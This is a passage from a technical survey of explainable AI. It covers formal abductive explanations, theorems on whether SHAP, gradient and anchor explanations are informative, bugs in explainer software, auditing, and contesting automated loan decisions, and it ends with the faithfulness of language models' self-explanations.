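| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

FAME gave larger explanations than VeriX+ on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that its explanations are "consistently" smaller. Its gain in speed is clearer. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME alone was 25 times as fast as VeriX+. Running VeriX+ afterwards took more than two minutes and left the average size unchanged, so most of the time was spent confirming that the explanation was minimal.

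These explanations cover very little of the feature space. No pixel's value could change by more than 0.05 for MNIST or 0.01 for the traffic signs. Even so, the explanations of the digits had to fix between a seventh and a third of the 784 pixels. The averages leave out images for which the network was already robust at that distance, because their explanations would have been empty.

Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a deeper network, ResNet-2B, which classifies small colour photographs. They describe their explanations as the first formal ones for such a complex architecture, but concede that the limits become less accurate as networks get deeper.

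### Networks that are easier to explain

Another option is to use a network whose structure makes explanations quick to compute. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) does this for graph networks, which classify items using information from the items linked to them. If the items are documents, for example, the features record which words each document contains.

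The model, a simple graph convolution, mixes each document's features with those of its neighbours several times and then applies a linear classifier. Each word in each nearby document therefore adds a fixed number of points for or against a class, as in the scorecard. Suppose three words contribute 3, 2 and −1 points to a class's lead over its only rival. If only the first word is fixed, then in the worst case the lead loses the 2 points and keeps the −1, which leaves 3 − 1 = 2. The class still wins, so the first word is sufficient for the prediction.

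The deletion method needs about (C − 1)n² arithmetic operations for C classes and n word-document pairs. With seven classes and 1,000 pairs, this is six million operations, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

The guarantee covers only the removal of words, because the worst case considers only words already present. Adding a new word to a neighbouring document could still change the class. Cavalcante and Rocha also fit decision trees to the explanations to obtain rules for the whole model. They extracted up to 83.8 per cent fewer rules than an earlier method, but these rules only approximate the model. Explaining a more complex graph network this way would require training a simpler network to imitate it, and the guarantee would apply only to the simpler network.

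Boumazouza and colleagues mention two other ways to reduce the computation needed, both from 2025. One explains a simplified version of the network, refining it when it is too coarse. This preserves the guarantee if the simplified version's possible outputs always include those of the original. The other trains a network to return a short list of sufficient features with each prediction. Unless the network's design ensures that the list is sufficient, someone still has to check that it is, and that check is coNP-complete for neural networks in general.

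None of these experiments involves a large language model. A set of words in a prompt guarantees such a model's output only if the output stays the same whatever text replaces the other words. If ten words can vary and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible replacements. The encoding that Gomes and colleagues use also requires a network made of linear steps and ReLU, whereas the attention layers in language models multiply values that both depend on the input. To test whether certain words were enough for a chatbot's answer, a user can replace the other words and count how often the answer stays the same, but this gives an estimate, as with Anchors, rather than a proof.

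## Does a true explanation tell the reader anything new?

A bank could prove that an explanation is true and still tell the applicant nothing new, for example if the explanation only restates the decision. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) separates such explanations from useful ones by comparing what a reader can rule out about the model before and after seeing the explanation.

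### Narrowing the list of possible models

The reader starts with a class of models, any of which might be the real one. When she sees the output, she rules out every model that would have given her a different output. When she sees the explanation, she also rules out every model for which it would have been wrong. An explanation is non-trivial if it lets her rule out at least one model that is consistent with the output.

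Suppose the applicant (1,1,1) knows only that the bank's model gives a yes or no based on three yes/no features. There are 2⁸ = 256 such models, and 128 of them approve her. The table shows how many remain possible after each explanation, if all eight inputs are equally likely.

| What the bank tells her | Models left |
|---|---|
| The model approved you | 128 |
| With a low income and no guarantor, you would have been declined | 64 |
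| High income and low debt were enough | 64 |
| The model approves exactly three-quarters of high-income applicants | 48 |
| A guarantor was enough | 16 |
| Your SHAP scores are 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24 | 1 |

The SHAP scores identify the model. They add up to 3/8, so the average output is 5/8 and the model approves five of the eight inputs. Only one arrangement of those five approvals gives income and low debt equal scores and the guarantor a score 1/8 higher.

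But few applicants could work this out. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework measures whether an explanation restricts the possible models, but not what that information is or how anyone could extract it. The explanation "A guarantor was enough" rules out fewer models, but the applicant can use it immediately.

### Testing the list on a random sample

With numerical features, the list of possible models is infinite, and ruling some of them out may make no practical difference. A decision tree's gradient, for example, is zero almost everywhere. If the bank reports a gradient of zero, the applicant can rule out trees that split at exactly her income. But for each of those trees, a nearly identical one that splits a fraction of a penny away stays on the list.

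Günther and colleagues therefore compare what the remaining models could do on a random sample:

1. Draw n inputs at random.
2. List every combination of outputs for these inputs that some model could produce, among those left after the reader has seen the output.
3. Make the same list for the models left after she has also seen the explanation.

The explanation is informative for samples of size n if it has a positive probability of shortening the list, and uninformative if it leaves the list unchanged with probability 1. The zero gradient is non-trivial but uninformative, because the near-copies can produce every combination that the excluded trees could. In the loan example, every non-trivial explanation is informative, because a sample of eight inputs may include all eight rows.

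An earlier version of the paper compared the lists by Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. The current test makes the negative results stronger because an explanation can pass it without reducing that complexity.

### What the theorems establish

The table summarises the main theorems, which assume numerical features and a distribution that leaves no region of the feature space empty.

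| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope | differentiable functions with limits on both slope and curvature |
| SHAP scores | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | trees of any depth |
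| Any changed case with a different class | trees of any depth; all differentiable functions | trees of limited depth; functions of limited slope, if the bank also reports the model's score for the changed case |
| The closest changed case | – | trees of any depth; all differentiable functions |

The negative results all have the same kind of proof. Each shows that any model that gives the applicant the same output as the real one can be altered so that the explanation is correct for it, without changing its outputs on any given random sample. The explanation therefore doesn't rule out any combination of outputs on the sample.

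For gradients, the alteration replaces the model with the real one inside a tiny ball around the applicant and joins the two smoothly. A small enough ball almost certainly contains no input from the sample. Limiting the slope doesn't prevent this, because a ripple of negligible height can still have any permitted slope at one point. A model can therefore stay very close to a straight line and still have a gradient at the applicant that reveals nothing about the line.

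Limiting the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, rules out such ripples. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.02 for each extra £1,000 at the applicant's present income, and this slope changes by at most 0.001 with each further £1,000. Then an extra £10,000 must raise the score by between 0.15 and 0.25. Without the limit, the gradient gives no such range. These theorems concern the exact gradient, which s-LIME's weights approach as the neighbourhood shrinks, so they don't directly cover LIME with a wide neighbourhood.

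A changed case gives the model's class at only one point, and a sufficiently flexible model could classify nearby points in any way. If the bank also gives the score, a limit on how fast the score can change lets the reader infer more. For example, approval might require a score above 0, and the changed case might score 0.3. If the score can change by at most 0.1 per £1,000 of income, the model also approves anyone whose income is within £3,000 of that case's and who is otherwise identical.

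The closest changed case is informative without any such limit, because it guarantees that every nearer input gets the same class as the applicant. An empty distance-restricted explanation expresses the same robustness. Practical programs seldom guarantee this, because they search for a close case without proving that it is the closest.

Limiting a tree's depth makes SHAP scores, anchors and changed cases informative because it limits the number of leaves. A tree with K levels of splits has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Fitting some samples requires all of them, so the tree has no extra leaf for matching the explanation too.

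### Two trees with the same scores

The proof for SHAP relies on the scores depending on only a small part of the feature space. Apart from the model's overall average, they depend only on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. With numerical features, a random input almost never shares a value with the applicant.

We can use this to build two very different trees with the same scores. Suppose a bank uses only income and savings, which are independent and each expressed as a percentile. The applicant is at the 75th percentile for income and the 60th for savings. Tree A approves everyone whose income is in the top half. Tree B gives the same decisions as tree A in three narrow bands and the opposite decisions everywhere else.

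| Savings percentile | Income percentile | Share of applicants | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59–61 | below 50 | 1% | declined | declined |
| 59–61 | 50 or above | 1% | approved | approved |
| any other | 24–26 | 2% | declined | declined |
| any other | 74–76 | 2% | approved | approved |
| any other | any other below 50 | 47% | declined | approved |
| any other | any other above 50 | 47% | approved | declined |

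Both trees approve the applicant, and both approve half of all applicants. If we fix her income, both approve everyone, and if we fix her savings, both approve half. SHAP uses only these four numbers, so it returns 1/2 for income and 0 for savings for both trees. Yet the trees disagree about 94 per cent of applicants, and narrower bands would bring that figure as close to 100 per cent as we like.

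A reader who knew that the tree had only one split could identify tree A from the scores. But SHAP counts as informative for trees limited to five levels of splits, and tree B fits within that limit. A reader who knew of the limit still couldn't tell the two trees apart, so an informative explanation can leave the main question unanswered.

The example also qualifies the paper's title. Tree A is about as simple as a model can be, but its scores are uninformative to anyone who knows only that the bank uses some decision tree. How informative the scores are depends on what the reader already knows about the model, so the bank would also have to disclose that the tree is simple.

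The negative result does not hold for a yes/no model that approves everyone. Its SHAP scores add up to 0, so its average output is 1, and the reader learns that the model declines almost nobody. For other trees, the proof requires only a small spare region in which to correct the average.

### Why exact rules escape

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows exceptions for 5 per cent of the matching inputs. Any finite sample can be enclosed in regions that make up less than that share, so all the sampled inputs could be exceptions. A precision of 1 allows no exceptions, so every model on the list must give the same class throughout the region that the rule covers, and a random sample may include inputs from that region.

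This works only if the region has positive probability. A sufficient set of yes/no features always meets this condition when every combination of answers can occur, but an abductive explanation with numerical features may not. For example, in the small neural network with three inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 were enough for class 1 but describe only a line. Among flexible models, this explanation is true but uninformative, because a random sample never falls on the line. The widened version, x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2, covers 37.5 per cent of the feature space and is informative.

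Günther and colleagues reach the same result for counterfactuals that change one feature by the smallest possible amount. The statement "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" applies only to people who match the applicant exactly on every other feature. Real incomes come in whole pounds, so such a person could exist, and the statement would then, strictly speaking, be informative. But with several detailed features, hardly any sample would contain such a person.

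Under the test, a true rule about a region counts as informative if the region has any positive probability, however small. Consider an exact rule that fixes 20 of 30 yes/no features. It guarantees the output for 1,024 inputs out of more than a billion, or about one in a million. If all inputs are equally likely, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one that matches the rule. The rule tells the applicant something about the model, but it probably won't apply to anyone she meets.

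### Certainty and probability

The negative results depend on a strict standard, under which the reader may rule out only what is impossible. If "high income, therefore approved" has a precision of 0.95, the chance that the model declines ten randomly chosen high earners is about one in ten trillion, but the reader still can't rule it out. Someone willing to reason with probabilities would learn a lot from the rule, since the output alone doesn't show how often other high earners are approved. Readers can likewise learn the model's average output from SHAP scores, even when the scores count as uninformative.

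Günther and colleagues prove that for flexible models, even a correctly computed explanation can't guarantee anything about the outputs on a finite set of other cases. Their theorems don't establish that the explanations have no content, because the paper leaves high-probability arguments for future research.

The negative results still hold when the reader receives any finite number of explanations, unless the explanations are overlapping anchors. In the loan model, for example, suppose the applicant learns that "income high" has a precision of exactly 3/4 and "income high and debt high" has a precision of exactly 1/2. If all inputs are equally likely, each rule has one exception, and it must be the same one. So there are no exceptions among high earners with low debt, and she has recovered the exact rule {I,D} from two inexact ones.

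The problem arises even when banks are honest. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) describes a talk that distinguished cooperative settings, where everyone wants accurate explanations, from adversarial ones, where a lender may prefer to hide its reasons. The speaker saw little value in seeking guarantees for adversarial settings. The theorems of Günther and colleagues apply to both settings, since they assume that the bank computes its explanations perfectly.

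An honest bank can make its explanations more informative by also disclosing a limit on the model's depth, slope or curvature. It can also report that the explanation is locally stable, which means that within a stated distance of the applicant, the gradient changes at no more than a stated rate. This limits curvature only near the applicant, so the bank needn't promise anything about the rest of the model. The programme of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) lists a talk on 9 December by Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper. The talk's abstract proposes adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations, which is close to proposing a semantics.

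### Answering a particular question

An applicant usually wants to know one thing, such as whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a theorem about such questions. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and it requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

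Suppose two banks each use a model whose only feature is income. The first approves everyone at or above the 50th percentile, and the second approves everyone between the 30th and the 80th. Both approve half of all applicants, including someone at the 75th percentile, so SHAP gives that person's income a score of 1/2 at either bank. If their income rose to the 85th percentile, only the first bank would still approve them.

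Suppose the applicant sees only the score and answers "yes" with probability q. She is right with probability q at one bank and 1 − q at the other. These probabilities add up to 1 for any q, just as they would if she ignored the score and tossed a coin. The general proof also changes the model near the applicant and adjusts it elsewhere to keep the scores the same.

Since the theorem concerns the worst case, it doesn't imply that SHAP scores are useless for typical models. If most banks favour higher incomes, a positive score for a high income will often be a good guide, but the applicant is then relying on her knowledge of banks as well as the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and running the model repeatedly to answer it, and they find that this can outperform complicated attribution methods. One run is enough to answer the question about the 85th percentile.

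*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem assumes complex functions, made of many linear pieces, and that it offers no clear way forward. The first objection is fair, but in making the second, *Sum-of-Parts* overlooks the advice to query the model directly. It also proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions: separate scores can't represent even one group of features that work together, while a score for the whole group can. In the loan model, income and low debt form such a group when there is no guarantor. But group scores don't answer the applicant's question either, unless someone defines what they imply about a change in her income.

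*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) describes a practical consequence, which it calls "reasons without recourse". These are features that an attribution method highlights even though acting on them would not change the prediction. For the declined applicant (0,0,0), SHAP gives income a score of −1/12, but raising his income alone wouldn't get him the loan. The paper proposes scoring each feature by the probability that changing it would lead to the desired outcome. In the loan example, income and debt score 0 and the guarantor scores 1. Like Bilodeau's recommendation, this method starts with the reader's question and runs the model to answer it.

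### Truth, fidelity and information

Researchers test explanations for fidelity far more often than they define what readers should learn from them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences. Of these, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, which is roughly what fidelity means here, but only 11 per cent formally defined any goal of explanation. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88 per cent. They argue that faithfulness is usually necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to give insight.

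The explanation "The model approved you" is true and agrees with the model on the only input it covers, but it rules out none of the 128 possible models on the applicant's list.

A false explanation can narrow the list just as much as a true one, so measuring informativeness can't replace checking whether the explanation is true. If the applicant believes "high income was enough", she is left with 16 models, the same number as if she believes "a guarantor was enough", but the first 16 don't include the bank's real model. The framework of Günther and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the method computes its explanation exactly, so the real model always stays on the list.

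An explanation with low fidelity can still be true and informative. The anchored explanation with weights of ½ on income and low debt imitates the loan model poorly, but its statement about inputs with the same weighted sum has no exceptions and cuts her list in half, to 64.

A true and informative explanation can still mislead a reader who takes it to mean something else. In the two-feature counterexample from Létoffé and colleagues, the SHAP scores are correct and reveal the model's average output, which the prediction alone doesn't. But a reader who uses them to judge which feature decided the output will pick the wrong one.

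## How can a recipient check that an explanation is true?

A guarantee covers only the model that the explanation program analysed. The applicant (1,1,1) can rely on "a guarantor was enough" only if that model is the one the bank uses, the solver and the rest of the program work correctly, and the statement covers the inputs she cares about. The bank can settle the last condition by stating the range of inputs in its letter, but she has no easy way to check the other two.

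### Whether the program has the right model

Random forests with the same trees can decide differently if they combine the trees' votes differently. Izza and colleagues distinguish forests in which every tree has one vote from those in which votes carry weights, as in the library scikit-learn. Suppose one tree votes for approval with a weight of 0.9, and two trees vote for refusal with a weight of 0.4 each. Counting votes gives a refusal by 2 to 1, but adding weights gives an approval by 0.9 to 0.8. If a program encodes the wrong kind of forest, its proofs apply to a different model from the one the bank uses.

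An update to other software can have the same effect. PyXAI is a publicly available program that computes exact explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Many of the boosted trees come from the XGBoost library, which adds a starting score to the trees' outputs. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, XGBoost changed how it stores this score after version 1.7.3, the last version that PyXAI then supported. With newer versions, PyXAI gave wrong predictions and explanations until its developers fixed this in version 2.0.0.

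Such a fault can escape notice. Suppose the bank writes the same loan model as a scorecard that starts every applicant at 1 point, adds 1 for a high income, 1 for low debt and 2 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 3. If a program left out the initial point, it would calculate that nobody without a guarantor can reach 3. Its explanation for the declined applicant (0,0,0) would then be that the lack of a guarantor was enough for refusal. This is false, because the bank approves (1,1,0). Checking the program's prediction for the applicant's own record wouldn't reveal the fault, since the bank declines him too. The bank would have to compare predictions on other records, such as (1,1,0) or (0,0,1).

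### Faults in an exact explainer

In a 2025 study, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested PyXAI's output against the standard definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations. They counted separately the abductive explanations that failed to guarantee the prediction and those that guaranteed it but contained an unnecessary feature. PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*.

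The developers admit that one bug made some explanations false. It affected random forests with two classes when equal numbers of trees voted for each class. Suppose a forest has two trees, one approving applicants with high income and the other approving those with low debt, and the bank treats a tie as a refusal. An explainer that treated a tie as an approval would give high income as a sufficient reason for approval, even though the bank refuses applicants with high income and high debt. The developers have fixed the bug. They say such cases were not very frequent in the study and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees.

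They put most of the other failures down to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions in the trees, such as "older than 5", instead of the instance's exact values. In their example, a model recommends a medicine to patients who are older than 5 and either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, PyXAI finds two explanations:

- The patient is older than 5 and at most 30.
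- The patient is older than 5 and unvaccinated.

Under the standard definition, the only abductive explanation is "aged 25", so the vaccination entry counts as superfluous in the study. But "older than 5 and unvaccinated" is true and also covers patients over 30. The developers argue that such conditions can help a doctor spot a mistake. A doctor who knows that children shouldn't take the medicine would object to "older than 5", but might see nothing wrong with "aged 25".

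This is a good answer to the charge of redundancy, which didn't imply that the explanations were false, but it doesn't excuse the bug with ties. The developers also say that PyXAI doesn't produce the false contrastive explanations in the study's examples if the user supplies a domain theory, which is a set of rules about how the conditions are connected (for instance, anyone over 30 is also over 5). A user who omits these rules may therefore get a false explanation even when the rest of the program works as intended. Someone checking an explanation needs to know which definition and which rules the program used.

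### Proofs about the explainer

Marques-Silva writes that the guarantees of logic-based explanation matter only if someone can check the programs for bugs. If the solver finds a counterexample, anyone with access to the model can easily check it by running the model on that input. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, the user needs other evidence. Some solvers can produce a proof, but even a correct proof applies only to the solver's encoding of the model.

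For monotonic models, in which a better answer never hurts the applicant, researchers have proved the explanation algorithm itself correct. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, introduced the algorithm. It tests one feature at a time, like the standard method, but without a solver. It keeps two versions of the instance and gives each freed feature its lowest value in one and its highest in the other. The feature stays free if the model returns the instance's class for both. For the applicant (1,1,1), the steps are:

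| Feature freed | Lowest version | Highest version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | (0,1,1), approved | (1,1,1), approved | income stays free |
| Debt | (0,0,1), approved | (1,1,1), approved | debt stays free |
| Guarantor | (0,0,0), declined | (1,1,1), approved | guarantor fixed again |

The result is {G}, after at most two runs of the model per feature.

Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, proved this algorithm correct with Coq, proof assistant software that checks every step of a proof. They then extracted a working program from the proof, so no programmer had to translate the algorithm by hand. They also proved that the algorithm works for a larger family of models, which they call stable classifiers, and report that the certified program scales well. Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025), in *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, extended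 the work to listing explanations of monotonic models.

The proof for monotonic models doesn't establish that the bank's model is monotonic. If the model approved small and large loans but declined medium ones, it could approve both the lowest and highest versions and still decline an input between them. Someone would have to prove monotonicity separately or choose a type of model that ensures it.

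### Auditing without access to the model

An applicant usually sees neither the model nor the program that explains it. Günther and colleagues note that a provider can make heuristic explanations look harmless. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that evaluation methods can rate false explanations highly.

Applicants could pool their letters and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many letters they would need. They treat a local explanation as a region around the instance together with a simple classifier that should imitate the model there. For Anchors, the region is the set of inputs that match the rule, and the classifier gives them all the same class. An auditor receives randomly drawn inputs with their decisions and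 explanations, but can't choose the inputs. An explanation counts as bad if its classifier disagrees with the model on at least a share γ of the inputs in its region. The auditor must estimate what share of all explanations are bad.

The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the probability that a random input falls in the smallest of the regions. Let ε be the larger of two tolerances, one for the estimated share and one for the threshold γ. For any auditor, there are a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of inputs is no more than

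> c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For a small ε, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method whose requirement grows in proportion to 1/λ, so small regions are the main obstacle.

To test a claim about a region, the auditor has to see other inputs from that region. If all eight rows of the loan model are equally likely, half of the letters can be used to test the rule "guarantor, therefore approved". If a rule covers only one input in a million, the applicants would need about a million letters to expect one further case that it covers.

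Regions can be even smaller for explanations based on a linear approximation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the inputs lie on three concentric spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. A linear explanation for a ball around any point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball or covers at most a share 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this share is less than one in a billion.

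They conclude that applicants without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy, and that an outside auditor would need more access. The lower bound is for the worst case, however, and they consider Anchors auditable for tables with few features. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because a list of SHAP scores doesn't specify a region or a classifier for that region.

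An auditor who can choose the model's inputs can estimate a rule's precision by sampling, as Anchors does, even if few real applicants match the rule. If the auditor knows that the model is monotonic, running it once on the worst matching case, such as (1,1,0) for {I,D}, can prove that the rule guarantees approval. One run also checks a contrastive explanation if the bank includes the changed record.

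### Which true explanation the applicant gets

Even with a perfect audit, the bank can choose which true explanation to give. For the applicant (1,1,1), {G} and {I,D} are both exact and minimal. If the bank accepts only spouses as guarantors and doesn't want to draw attention to this, it can give her {I,D}, which also rules out fewer possible models than {G} does.

The bank has less freedom with other applicants. It can't leave the guarantor out of a correct explanation for (1,0,1), (0,1,1) or (0,0,1), because {G} is the only abductive explanation of each approval. Every abductive explanation of a refusal also includes the lack of a guarantor. A model with many overlapping ways to be approved would give the bank more freedom.

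A recipient of {I,D} therefore can't conclude that the guarantor was irrelevant. She could ask for all her abductive explanations, or ask whether the guarantor entry was relevant, which has only one true answer. The bank could also commit in advance to a rule for choosing which explanation to give, such as the one with the fewest features, with ties broken in a published order. In her case, this rule would select {G}.

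On 27 February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU Court of Justice held that someone subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An explanation of a different model, such as a surrogate that disagrees with the bank's model, would be hard to defend under this ruling. But {G} and {I,D} both describe the bank's actual model, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the bank should disclose.

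### Using an explanation to contest a decision

A declined loan applicant may care less about how the model works than about whether it was wrong. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. They count a decision as wrong if it differs from the one warranted by the applicant's true features and the level of risk the lender accepts.

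They argue that the usual explanations show at most that an error exists somewhere near the applicant. For example, the model declines (1,0,0) but approves (1,1,0), an applicant who differs only in debt. If two such similar people should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. LIME provides even weaker evidence. Suppose LIME's surrogate model gives income a negative weight where a higher income should improve the chance of repayment. If the surrogate is accurate enough, the model's estimated probability must be wrong for some nearby input, but every decision could still be correct.

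Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence:

- **Wrong entries:** The bank recorded high debt, but the applicant's debt is low, and the model would approve the corrected record.
- **Conflicting models:** The bank could have trained other, equally well-supported models that would approve the applicant.
- **Missing facts:** The applicant has relevant evidence that the model doesn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better job.

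Disagreement between models can be used to estimate the minimum chance that a model is wrong about an applicant. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 70 decline the applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 models are wrong. If her recorded features are accurate, a model drawn at random from this process has an estimated chance of at least 30 per cent of being wrong about her. That would give the bank a serious reason to review the case, though it doesn't prove that she should get the loan.

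Exact explanations can help a recipient find wrong entries in his record. If a set of features was sufficient for a refusal, any correction that reverses the decision must change at least one of them. The applicant (1,0,0) has the explanation "high debt and no guarantor", so he should check those two entries first. Correcting his income alone couldn't reverse the refusal. The explanation doesn't show that either entry is wrong, so he still needs to see his record and prove any mistake.

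Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence. They read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include "what-if" access, which lets an applicant run the model on a limited number of other inputs. She could also use this access to test the bank's explanations. They acknowledge that the access could reveal trade secrets, and that training extra models and reviewing new evidence would cost the bank money.

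### Explanations that language models write about themselves

A large language model can produce an explanation along with its answer, with almost no extra computation. If asked whether two product listings describe the same camera, it might answer "yes" and add that the matching model name was the main reason. Unlike an abductive explanation, this statement has no fixed truth conditions. It could mean that the name was enough for the answer, that a different name would have changed the answer, or only that people usually consider the name important.

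In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. They used three models, ten datasets and several prompt wordings. They asked the models to score how much each part of the records contributed to the answer, and to produce changed records that should reverse it. The explanations were "often unstable, weakly faithful", and the scores agreed poorly with the evidence from the changed records.

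To run these tests, the researchers had to give the explanations a meaning. A changed record is the simplest case. Once someone specifies the new value, they can test "with a different resolution, I would have said no" by making the change and running the model again. A score such as "model name: 0.8" or "income: +0.3" can't be called true or false until someone separately defines importance.

Established methods that change the records and observe the model's answers produced more reliable explanations, but were prohibitively expensive for language models. Teofili and colleagues therefore built Ellmer, which uses the model's own explanation to decide which changes to try first. The evidence still comes from running the model on changed records. Ellmer's explanations were about as good as those of the established methods and cost up to ten times less.
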